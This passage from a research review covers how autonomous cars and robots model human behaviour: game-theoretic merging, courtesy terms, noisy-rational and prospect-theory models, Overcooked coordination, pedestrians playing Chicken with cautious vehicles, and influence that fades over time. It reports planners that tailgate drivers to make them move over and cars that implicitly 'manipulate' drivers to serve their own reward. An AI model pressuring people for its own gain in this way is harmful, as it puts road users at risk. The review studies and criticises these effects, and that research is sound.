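The car can therefore accept a small loss now, such as moving into a less preferred lane, for a better position later. Fisac and colleagues compared this planner with the lower level alone in three highway manoeuvres.

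| Manoeuvre | Lower level alone | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, starting ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Merge, starting behind the driver | Passes the driver but does not merge | Passes and merges in front |
| Overtake, starting in the driver's lane | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes and returns to the lane |

Success here meant getting in front of the human driver, so the comparison favours assertive driving. One version of the two-level planner began overtaking by tailgating the driver to press them into changing lanes, and used the other lane only if the driver stayed put. Another reached almost 40 metres per second while overtaking, about 5 above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues reply that solving the game does not make a car aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the reward the designer chooses. In these tests, the car's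 reward included a preference for being ahead of the human.

To test whether the advantage came only from looking further ahead, Fisac and colleagues extended the lower level's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several paths. The car still failed to overtake. When the simulated driver kept to a slow, constant speed, the car repeatedly predicted that the driver would accelerate out of its way and then had to brake abruptly. This supports their view that the assumption about what the driver knows was at fault. But the upper level looked five seconds ahead, and a fair comparison at that length was too slow to compute, so the horizon may still explain part of the difference.

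Fisac and colleagues normally left out the influence term, the second term in Sadigh's gradient. Their lower level predicted the driver's response to a plan, improved the plan with that response held fixed, and repeated the process. In their most worrying result, they put the term back, and the car tried to merge before it had passed the driver's car and the two collided. In other situations the term made no difference. Trautman had rejected conditional prediction for robots in crowds because it would make them aggressive, and this collision is an example of that danger. But the danger comes from assuming that people foresee the whole plan and make way in advance, an assumption that conditional prediction does not require.

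The upper level's noisy-rational driver offers some protection against bad predictions. Its *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. The car overtook with β = 1 but stayed behind with β below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made a collision more likely. A designer could therefore make the car more cautious by lowering β when the model predicts badly.

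All these results come from a simulated driver, which planned its own path by optimisation and correctly predicted what the car would do over the next half second. They are evidence about how the planners differ, but not about how people would respond to a car that tailgates them.

### Courtesy and social preferences

A planner that predicts people well can also exploit them well. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that selfish rewards did little harm while cars treated people as obstacles, because those cars stayed out of the way. Once cars can anticipate that people will brake, the same rewards lead them to cut people off. Sun and colleagues kept the best-response model and changed what the car optimises. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and add a courtesy term:

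$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\ C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, C_H^alt is the driver's cost under a baseline alternative, and λ_c sets how courteous the car is. The car is penalized for making the driver worse off than the baseline but not rewarded for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

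If the baseline in the merge example is a road without the car, the driver keeps speed and gets +2. Merging leaves the driver with −1, a loss of 3, so it is worth 10 − 3λ_c to the car. Waiting leaves the driver with +2, so it is worth 0. The car therefore merges if λ_c is below 10/3 and waits if it is higher.

Choosing a baseline means judging what drivers are entitled to. Sun and colleagues considered three baselines: a road without the car, a car that does everything it can to help the driver, and a car that carries on as before. In one simulation, a driver wanted to turn right into the path of the courteous car. With either of the first two baselines, the car slowed down to let the driver go. With the third, it went first, because the driver would have had to wait for it anyway.

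In simulated lane changes, raising the courtesy weight λ_c made the car leave a larger gap in front of the driver, and when the driver was going faster, the car merged behind instead. On a partly blocked road, a car with a very high λ_c reversed to stop another vehicle from getting in the driver's way. Sun and colleagues concede that this may be impractical on real roads. The manoeuvre also shows how courtesy towards one person can disadvantage another.

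Sun and colleagues also asked whether human drivers are courteous. They learned one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it from 100 lane changes recorded on a California highway, then used both to reproduce 53 others from the same highway. The paths from the courteous function were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Since the 53 lane changes weren't used for learning, the improvement isn't just a result of having an extra parameter to fit. However, a driver who cares only about avoiding a rear-end collision would also leave room, so the result doesn't settle why people do it.

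Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from social psychology called *social value orientation*. It describes how a person trades off their own reward against someone else's as an angle φ:

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

An angle of 0° is purely selfish, 45° gives both rewards equal weight, and 90° is purely altruistic. In the merge example, a car with angle φ would value merging at 10 cos φ − sin φ and waiting at 2 sin φ, so it would merge at any angle from 0° to about 73°. That threshold matches λ_c = 10/3, because tan 73.3° is about 10/3. The angle and the courtesy term differ when the car could make the driver better off than the baseline, because only a positive φ rewards this.

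Schwarting and colleagues estimated other drivers' angles from how they moved, and predicted the vehicles' paths by computing an equilibrium between them. On recorded highway driving, including the angles reduced prediction errors by 25%. This improves on using a single fixed reward for everyone, but it only partly addresses the charge of selfishness. A car that knows which drivers are generous can better predict who will give way, and a selfish car could use that to cut in front of the most generous ones. Someone still has to choose the car's own angle or its λ_c. Sun and colleagues point out that copying human drivers may not be the right choice, since people may want autonomous cars to be more considerate than human drivers.

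### Recent work and the step to real roads

Researchers have since extended game-theoretic planning to many more kinds of traffic. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys its use on highways, on-ramps, roundabouts, intersections without signals and racetracks. Leader-follower games remain common for merging. Researchers also use Bayesian games when other drivers' goals are uncertain. In these games, each player has beliefs about the others' rewards, similar to the beliefs in Sadigh's probing method. Racing is the clearest case against the simple best-response model, because racers deliberately block and bluff.

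The newest planners, such as Liu and colleagues' 2026 framework, mainly relax the assumptions that the car knows what drivers want and that drivers are fully rational. That framework also handles several vehicles at once, whereas Fisac and colleagues considered only one car and one driver because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

Tests with people have advanced more slowly than the algorithms. Sadigh's experiments used a few drivers in a desktop simulator, and Fisac et al. used only a simulated driver. Sun et al. and Schwarting et al. each combined simulation with recordings of people who were not reacting to the planner. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) comes a little closer to real driving. In its experiments, people meet an autonomous vehicle at intersections in virtual reality, and the vehicle's behaviour can depend on theirs.

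Simulators may misrepresent how much a car would influence people on the road. Some participants may yield less readily than they would in traffic because misjudging a gap cannot hurt them, while others may yield more readily because they are not in a hurry. The experiments were also short, and a car's influence may fade as people get used to it. Even lasting influence might be objectionable. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the driver's actions.

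## People as imperfect decision-makers

The best-response model predicts with certainty that a driver will brake for a merging car. Real drivers sometimes misjudge a gap or look away, and a planner that assigns no probability to such mistakes will take risks it should avoid. Many researchers therefore still assume that people pursue goals, but imperfectly. They disagree about whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

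### Random mistakes

The *noisy-rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, makes an action exponentially more likely as its expected reward R(a) rises:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

If the rationality coefficient β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the prediction approaches the best response. In the merge example, a driver who faces a merging car compares −1 for yielding with −50 for keeping speed, so

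$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}) = \frac{e^{-\beta}}{e^{-\beta} + e^{-50\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-49\beta}}$$

The probability that the driver yields exceeds the 10/11 needed to make merging worthwhile only if β is above ln(10)/49, or about 0.047. The car should therefore wait at β = 0.04, where the driver yields 88% of the time, but merge at β = 0.05, where the driver yields 92% of the time. Raising β from 1 to 2 doesn't change the car's decision, because the driver is already almost certain to yield.

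These values depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the driver's payoffs were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.0047, so engineers cannot reuse a β from one task in another without checking the units.

The model also uses the same β for small and large stakes. When the car waits, the driver gains only 2 points by keeping speed, and with β = 0.047 the model predicts that 48% of drivers would slow down for no reason. To predict that 99% keep speed, β must be about 2.3, but then the chance that a driver fails to brake for a merging car is below one in 10⁴⁸. No value of β fits a driver who handles small choices well but misses one merging car in ten. Such a driver fails to see the car rather than weighing the payoffs badly.

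The model's main defect is that it cannot predict a mistake that most people make. Whatever the value of β, it never gives an action with a lower reward a higher probability than one with a higher reward, as Stanford AI Lab points out in an article on risk-aware robots. With two options, the worse one can therefore have a probability of at most 50%.

### Risk and short-sightedness

Risk produces mistakes of this kind. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced the expected reward with a value from *prospect theory*, an account of risky choice from behavioural economics. The theory distorts both rewards and probabilities:

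$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & R \ge 0 \\ -\ell\,(-R)^{b} & R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With a and b below 1, the difference between two large rewards feels smaller than the same difference between two small ones. With ℓ above 1, losses count for more than gains. The function w typically makes small probabilities look larger and large ones smaller, and a separate version of it applies to losses. Kwon and colleagues then put the distorted value into the same exponential formula, so the modelled person still makes random mistakes.

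In one test of the idea, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Under the noisy-rational model, people must be at least as likely to choose the unstable tower as the stable one. If a = 0.5 and people judge the probabilities correctly, however, the stable tower feels worth √20, or about 4.5, and the unstable one 0.2 × √105, or about 2.0. Overweighting the 20% chance of success would push people towards the unstable tower, so they prefer the stable one only if the diminishing value of points outweighs that effect.

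Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey chose the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with the robot in a laboratory and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. When it used the risk-aware model, the person and robot finished faster and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant, though ten people is a small sample.

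In a separate survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would incur a late-return fee. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. The risk-aware model matched these answers better than the noisy-rational one. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red and stopping was the better choice, the two models matched the answers equally well.

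The risk-aware model fits better partly because it has five extra parameters and Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. But the noisy-rational model fails because it ranks actions by expected reward, not simply because it has too few parameters. The failure is also limited, since people chose the better option in 93% of trials when one was clearly better. People gave up only one point on average by choosing the stable tower, but a robot that predicted the wrong tower could move its arm into their way.

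People may also choose badly because they do not look far enough ahead. Dragan describes a study with Bestick and colleagues in which people took an object from a robot and placed it somewhere else. The model assumes that the person chooses the most comfortable grip at the moment of the handover:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t}\ r(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The robot and the person share the reward r, which is only the person's comfort at time t, but the robot plans for comfort over the whole task. Suppose that taking a mug by the handle causes 1 unit of discomfort at the handover and 6 at the shelf, where the person has to twist their arm. Taking it by the body causes 2 units and then 1. The short-sighted person takes the handle, for a total of 7 units instead of 3. If the robot turns the mug so that reaching the handle causes 3 units, the person takes the body without having to think about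 the shelf.

This model predicts that a person will choose the action that is worse overall, without assuming any random noise. It also gives the robot a way to help, by making the option that is best in the long run the easiest one now.

### Limited reasoning about the other side

People may also fail to think through what another decision-maker will do. *Level-k* models describe this by the number of steps of reasoning a player takes. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to a player one level below.

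| Level | What the driver does | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yields, in case the car merges | Waits, in case the driver keeps speed |
| 2 | Keeps speed, expecting the car to wait | Merges, expecting the driver to yield |
| 3 | Yields, expecting the car to merge | Waits, expecting the driver to keep speed |

The prediction reverses with each extra step of reasoning. If both drivers are at level 2, they crash because each responds sensibly to a mistaken belief about the other. A planner that uses this model therefore needs information about how many steps of reasoning a particular driver uses.

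*Quantal response* models instead apply the noisy-rational formula to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players make mistakes, and each correctly allows for the other's. If the car merges with probability q and the driver yields with probability p, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(51q - 2)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(110p - 100)}}$$

The expressions in brackets are the driver's average gain from yielding and the car's average gain from merging. In the solution for β = 0.02, the car merges 32% of the time and the driver yields 57% of the time. The model has the same defect as the noisy-rational model, because each player still favours the action that is better on average. Level-k models avoid this defect by allowing people to be wrong about the machine.

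Models that combined limited reasoning with random error worked well in the two-player games that Zhu and colleagues studied, especially when the level of reasoning and the amount of error could both vary from game to game. This is a reason not to assign people one fixed level of reasoning.

### Learning a human model from play

Engineers can also train a network to copy what people do, without a theory of their behaviour. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a joint reward of 20 points. The study's five kitchens create different problems, such as narrow spaces where the cooks collide.

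Agents trained by playing against copies of themselves had already beaten experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that cooperation is different, because a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their example, an agent plans for a human who plays perfectly. When the human errs, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in a competitive game, but only 1 instead of the expected 8 in a cooperative game.

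The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in two. They trained one network to imitate the players in each half. An agent then practised with the first imitator, and the second served as a simulated person for testing. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with the first imitator did considerably better with it.

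Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and agents trained in a small population of other agents (p < 0.01).

This analysis left out 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be provoking the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over the population remained. The benefit was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to play with awkward partners, which the imitators could not do because their behaviour was fixed.

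The self-play agent coordinated poorly with people. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only one and waited there while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and could lead or follow.

It's less clear that the agent needed human data. An imitator makes varied mistakes, so practising with one may simply teach an agent to cope with variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because their population of agents did no better with people. But that population had only three members. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a more varied population that included partners of different skill levels. It outperformed agents trained with a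 human imitator, including when the partners were real people. For teamwork, training with many different partners can therefore be more useful than training with an imperfect copy of the average one. Such training does not by itself let the planner predict what a particular person will do.

Later agents have outperformed that one, at least with simulated partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trained its agent with 16 varied partners and tested it with a model that imitates human players. In the most cramped kitchen, the agent averaged 149 points, against 119 for the method of Strouse and colleagues, a difference of about one and a half soups per game.

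An agent's score with an imitator is only partial evidence of how well it will work with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitators with the people they imitated, using each player's share of the cooking and deliveries in three kitchens. The imitators did not cover the full range of human play, so an agent that does well with them may still fail with some people.

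### Mistakes that repeat

People's mistakes also tend to be consistent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A on four days, although route B is shorter. If the person's goal of reaching the office quickly is already given, the noisy-rational model treats each detour as a separate random error and still predicts route B on the fifth day.

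Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, and J(π) is its expected total reward:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

The planner starts with this distribution and updates it as it observes the person. Suppose that 90% of people habitually take route B and 10% take route A, and that everyone follows their habit 95% of the time. On the first day, the chance that the person takes route A is 14%. After four days of route A, the person almost certainly belongs to the minority, so the chance rises to about 95%, whereas a model that treats mistakes as independent would keep it at 14%.

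A game has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that turns a random vector into a policy. The training rewarded policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. They then sampled 50,000 policies, had them play Overcooked, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the play so far. Neither network used human data, but the goal must be known for the method to work.

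On recordings of people in three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted no better than random guessing. The new model was nearly as accurate as an imitation model trained on human games, although it had less than three minutes to learn about each person. The noisy-rational model failed partly because people's most common action was standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those moments out, its predictions improved but were still less accurate than those of the other two models.

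The new model also produced better teammates than the noisy-rational model in tests with a simulated person. Oddly, agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory were harder to train. The result supports training with consistently imperfect partners, but the ability to adapt to one person improved predictions without clearly improving teamwork.

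### Language models as stand-ins for people

Much larger datasets now allow a single network to predict choices across many tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It can predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) acknowledges that Centaur outperformed specialised models of the individual tasks, but argues that it models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it.

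A planner can do without an explanation of people's behaviour if its predictions are good enough, but it must predict how people would respond to actions it has not yet taken, possibly over many steps. This is harder than predicting someone's next choice from their real choices so far, because early errors in a simulation affect everything that follows. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) evaluated Centaur on both predicting and generating behaviour, and judged that it was not yet an adequate substitute for human participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, proposing that such models simulate particular kinds of people in new experiments, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, but it calls for continual checks against new human data.

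Developers already use language models as simulated customers to test AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and tended to rate the agents more favourably. An agent that passes such a test may have had little practice with confused or annoyed customers.

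*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. Developers therefore cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount, and an average may look accurate even when predictions for some groups are poor.

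### How accurate a human model needs to be

Better predictions are useful only if they change what the machine does. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, argue that a model should be most accurate about the behaviour that most affects whether an encounter succeeds. When a robot helps someone make tea, it matters how quickly the person understands the robot's movements. A detailed model of the person's arms adds little there, but it matters a great deal when the robot hands over dishes. They add that people can't tell from a network trained on human data which behaviour matters, so high average accuracy cannot show that the network is fit for a particular use.

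Frequent replanning can make up for a crude model of people when mistakes do little harm, but a merging car may not get the chance to correct its first mistake. In another study that Dragan describes, 234 people worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of points as quickly as possible. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, which people often did not do. Even so, a robot that recalculated the plan each time its partner reached a point finished significantly faster than one that kept to its original plan.

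A car can also save its more expensive models for the moments that need them. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, gave a simulated car three models of another driver. The cheapest assumed constant velocity. The next assumed that the driver would plan well but expect the car to hold its own velocity, and planning with it took about twice as long. The best-response model took about four times as long as the cheapest. The car switches to a richer model if

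$$\hat{r}_{\text{rich}} - r_{\text{simple}} > \lambda\,(T_{\text{rich}} - T_{\text{simple}})$$

where r̂ is an estimate of the reward with the richer model, T is planning time, and λ is the price of that time. To avoid the full cost of planning with both models, the car estimates how a small change to its current plan would affect the driver and its own reward.

Sripathy and colleagues tested a car that switches between models of the other driver, using 30 starting positions in each of three situations. In a merge into a tight gap, only the best-response model predicted that the driver would yield. The switching car used that model for the merge and one that needed less computation before and after. It earned almost as much reward with much less computation. When the task was to make room for another driver, a car with a high λ switched too late and lost more reward, because it estimated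 the benefit of switching only one step ahead and the driver took longer than that to use the space. All the drivers were simulated, so the study is better evidence of how much computation switching saves than of how well any of the models predicts people.

Planning with a detailed but slightly wrong model can be worse than planning with a crude one. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a planner with an exact model of its partner did well. When it planned for one imitator but played with the other, the pair often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing, even though both imitators had learned from games in the same kitchen. The planner and the imitators always chose their most likely action, so no random move broke the loop. Agents trained by trial and error with a randomly varying imitator did much better.

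Errors in the human model matter even more when a machine uses behaviour to work out what people want. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when their goal is known, it cannot reliably recover the goal from their behaviour. In the cup task, people chose the stable tower 75% of the time. Under the noisy-rational model, this implies

$$\beta\,(R_{\text{stable}} - R_{\text{unstable}}) = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.1$$

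If β is 0.1 and the unstable tower is worth 21 points, the choices imply that the stable one is worth 32, although it earned 20. If β is 1, they imply that it is worth 22. The choices alone are not enough to determine which β is right, because they depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward.

A small share of inattentive people can greatly distort what a machine infers about people's goals. Suppose that 90% of drivers brake for a merging car and the other 10% do not see it. With β = 1, the noisy-rational model fits this behaviour only if a crash is ln(9), or about 2.2 points, worse than yielding, when the true difference is 49. A machine that learned drivers' goals this way would infer that they barely mind crashing. Allowing for a 10% chance that a driver has not seen the car would remove the error, but recordings of braking alone do not show whether a driver who failed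 to brake did not look or did not care.

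## People who learn, push back and exploit caution

Real drivers remember what happened last time, but in most of the models so far, a driver responds to a car's hundredth merge the same way as to its first. In the fully strategic view, people form expectations about a machine and act on them, so a planner must account for how people will respond to its whole policy, not only its next action.

Suppose a car starts to merge but returns to its lane if the driver behind does not slow down. A driver who has never met such a car yields, as the best-response model predicts, and gets −1. Once drivers know the policy, the bluff stops working, because they can keep their speed, make the car retreat and get +2.

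### The merge as a game of Chicken

The merge example is a version of *Chicken*, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the merge, both sides want to go first, but each would rather give way than crash. The two equilibria described earlier are *pure*, meaning neither side randomises. The merge also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both sides randomise.

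If the car merges with probability q, the driver gets −q on average by yielding and 2 − 52q by keeping speed. If the driver yields with probability p, the car gets 110p − 100 by merging and 0 by waiting. In the mixed equilibrium neither side can gain by favouring one action, so each pair of payoffs must be equal:

$$-q = 2 - 52q \;\Rightarrow\; q = \tfrac{2}{51} \approx 3.9\%, \qquad 110p - 100 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 90.9\%$$

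| Equilibrium | Car merges | Driver yields | Car's average payoff | Driver's average payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver gives way | 100% | 100% | +10 | −1 | 0 |
| Car gives way | 0% | 0% | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Both randomise | 3.9% | 90.9% | 0 | −0.04 | About 1 in 280 |

In the mixed equilibrium, how often each side yields depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the car's penalty for a crash were 1,000 instead of 100, the car would still merge 4% of the time, but the driver would yield 99% of the time instead of 91%. Drivers would yield more often to a car with a larger crash penalty, which is the opposite of exploiting its caution. Exploitation makes more sense as a move to the pure equilibrium in which the car waits.

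Drivers can reach that equilibrium through experience. Yielding is the better choice only if the car merges more than 2/51 of the time, and a car that always waits is below that threshold. Suppose a driver starts by putting the chance of a merge at 50%, as if they had seen one merge and one wait, and then keeps count. After 24 more waits in a row, the driver's estimate is 1 in 26, which is just under 2/51, so from then on the driver keeps speed.

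By the same calculation, a car that merged slightly more than 4% of the time would give drivers a reason to yield. But it would have to go ahead with those merges even when a driver had not slowed down, because the deterrent is a small risk of a crash, and drivers who knew the car would back off would face no such risk. A reputation for merging also has no effect on a driver who is not looking.

### Pedestrians and cautious cars

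*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to people crossing in front of self-driving cars. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that pedestrians now usually give way to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and it follows the law, so pedestrians can step out safely whenever it has enough room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, when Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in the model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian went from yielding to crossing first.

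This argument depends on very small risks. Suppose that crossing first saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that being hit would be as bad as losing 10 million seconds (about four months). Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop and self-driving cars always stopped, stepping out would be worthwhile for a pedestrian who could not tell them apart only once fewer than 1% of cars had human drivers. One who could recognise a self-driving car could step out in front of the first one they met. According to TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, Millard-Ball accepts that either pedestrians must be able to recognise the cars or few human drivers can remain.

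If the condition holds, self-driving cars would be slow in dense city centres, and people might walk or cycle instead. Millard-Ball describes two ways planners could respond. They could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and punishing jaywalkers, or give the streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the centre. Self-driving cars might also exploit one another by cutting in front of cars they predict will brake.

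Surveys suggest that people expect self-driving cars to be safer to cross in front of than cars with human drivers. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises several of them. In one, 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers, and rated the risk as lower. In another, with 589 people in China, those who trusted the cars more were more willing to cross. These surveys used questionnaires, and people may be more careful in front of a real car.

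People's behaviour may change suddenly as self-driving cars become more common. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, analysed a game between a cyclist and a vehicle at a junction. One version averages the payoffs of self-driving and human-driven vehicles, weighted by the share p that are self-driving. If the cyclist yields, the vehicle gets 15 − 8p by going and 1 + 9p by stopping, so it does better by stopping once p is above 14/17, or about 82%. The cyclist then does best to ride on, and this is the only equilibrium. Below 82%, there is also an equilibrium in which the cyclist yields and the vehicle goes.

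The 82% figure follows from payoffs that make a self-driving vehicle prefer stopping even when the cyclist is giving way, so it is not a forecast. In another of their games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues gave the car the right of way and made the pedestrian fear a penalty for crossing illegally. In one equilibrium with a moderate penalty, the pedestrian crosses half the time and the car slows down three-quarters of the time, so in one encounter in eight the pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has not slowed. With a large enough penalty, the pedestrian always waits, which supports Millard-Ball's point that enforcement could keep traffic flowing.

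### Sequential Chicken

In the simple game, each side chooses once, but a pedestrian and a car approach each other over several seconds and can change speed on the way. *Sequential Chicken*, a model Fox and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides the approach into a series of small games. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) present the model as a remedy for the freezing robot problem, which they attribute to pedestrians learning that a cautious vehicle will always stop.

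In the model, the vehicle is y squares from the point where the two paths cross, and the pedestrian is x squares from it. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). The model measures everything in seconds. Going slow costs time, and arriving at the crossing point together costs both sides a fixed number of seconds, U_crash. This number represents how much time a person would give up to avoid the collision. The value of each position to the two sides is

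$$v_t(y, x) = V\Big(\big[\,v_{t+1}(y - i,\ x - j)\,\big]_{i,j \in \{1,2\}}\Big)$$

where i and j are the numbers of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian move on turn t. The four combinations of i and j make up a small game, and V gives each side's average reward in its equilibrium. The algorithm starts from the possible endings and works backwards.

If both sides make the same choice, they stay on course to collide and must play again. If only one slows down, the other passes first and the conflict is over. In equilibrium, each side's chance of slowing down on a given turn is small at first and rises towards one half as they get closer. If each side has a 10% chance of slowing down, the chance that the conflict ends on that turn is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If each has a 50% chance, it rises to 50%. Some chance of a collision always remains, which gives the other side a reason to yield.

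### A test with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox tested the model with OpenPodcar2, a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle chose its speed by playing Sequential Chicken with an assumed U_crash of 100 seconds. Soni and Fox told volunteers that the vehicle would change speed, as a human driver would, either to let them pass or to try to pass first. A safety operator on board could cut the power at any time. If the operator had to, the volunteer counted as "dead" and failed that crossing.

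Of 5,773 recorded states, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle won 43%. To create more contests, the operator started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost, which pushes the win rate towards half. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of who is naturally bolder.

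The timing of people's decisions is better evidence for the model. Almost nobody had slowed down 4 metres from the crossing point, but almost everyone had before reaching it, and the model's curve closely matched this rise. It fitted less well in the last metre, where the predicted chance of slowing approached one half but nearly everyone slowed. Few people got that close without having already given way. Soni and Fox acknowledge that other models might fit the data better. For example, a person who simply becomes more nervous as a vehicle approaches would also slow down more often near the crossing point.

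The best fit put U_crash at only 3 seconds, although Soni and Fox would expect people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. People may have been confident that the operator would stop the vehicle, or U_crash may cover near misses as well as collisions. If arriving together carried a one-in-a-million chance of an injury worth 3 million seconds, the average penalty would be 3 seconds. Discomfort at having a vehicle so close could produce a penalty of the same size without any injury. Soni and Fox favour having vehicles use this discomfort to deter people from pushing in, since it would not put them in real danger.

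The operator made three emergency stops. Each volunteer involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there hadn't been one. Three cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they are direct examples of people taking advantage of a safety measure they know about.

The safety rules also made the encounters unlike real traffic. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. Neither side was supposed to swerve. Soni and Fox did not test a vehicle that always yields, so the experiment does not show that Sequential Chicken gets a vehicle through a crowd faster than always yielding would. The model also has no memory, so it treats a person's twentieth crossing like their first and leaves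 out the learning that is supposed to cause the problem.

### Influence that fades with experience

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) studied this learning directly. They used a best-response planner like Sadigh's and rewarded a simulated car for slowing down a human driver without colliding. Participants met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, while 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and then chose whether to yield or pass.

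The car influenced people at first, but the effect faded. Online participants passed it significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = 5.8, p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded at the start. The ten drivers also got further along the road by the end, in all three settings. Their average gain works out to about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual gains (from t = 5.95 for 30 comparisons). This is large, but the 30 comparisons came from only ten people, so they were not independent.

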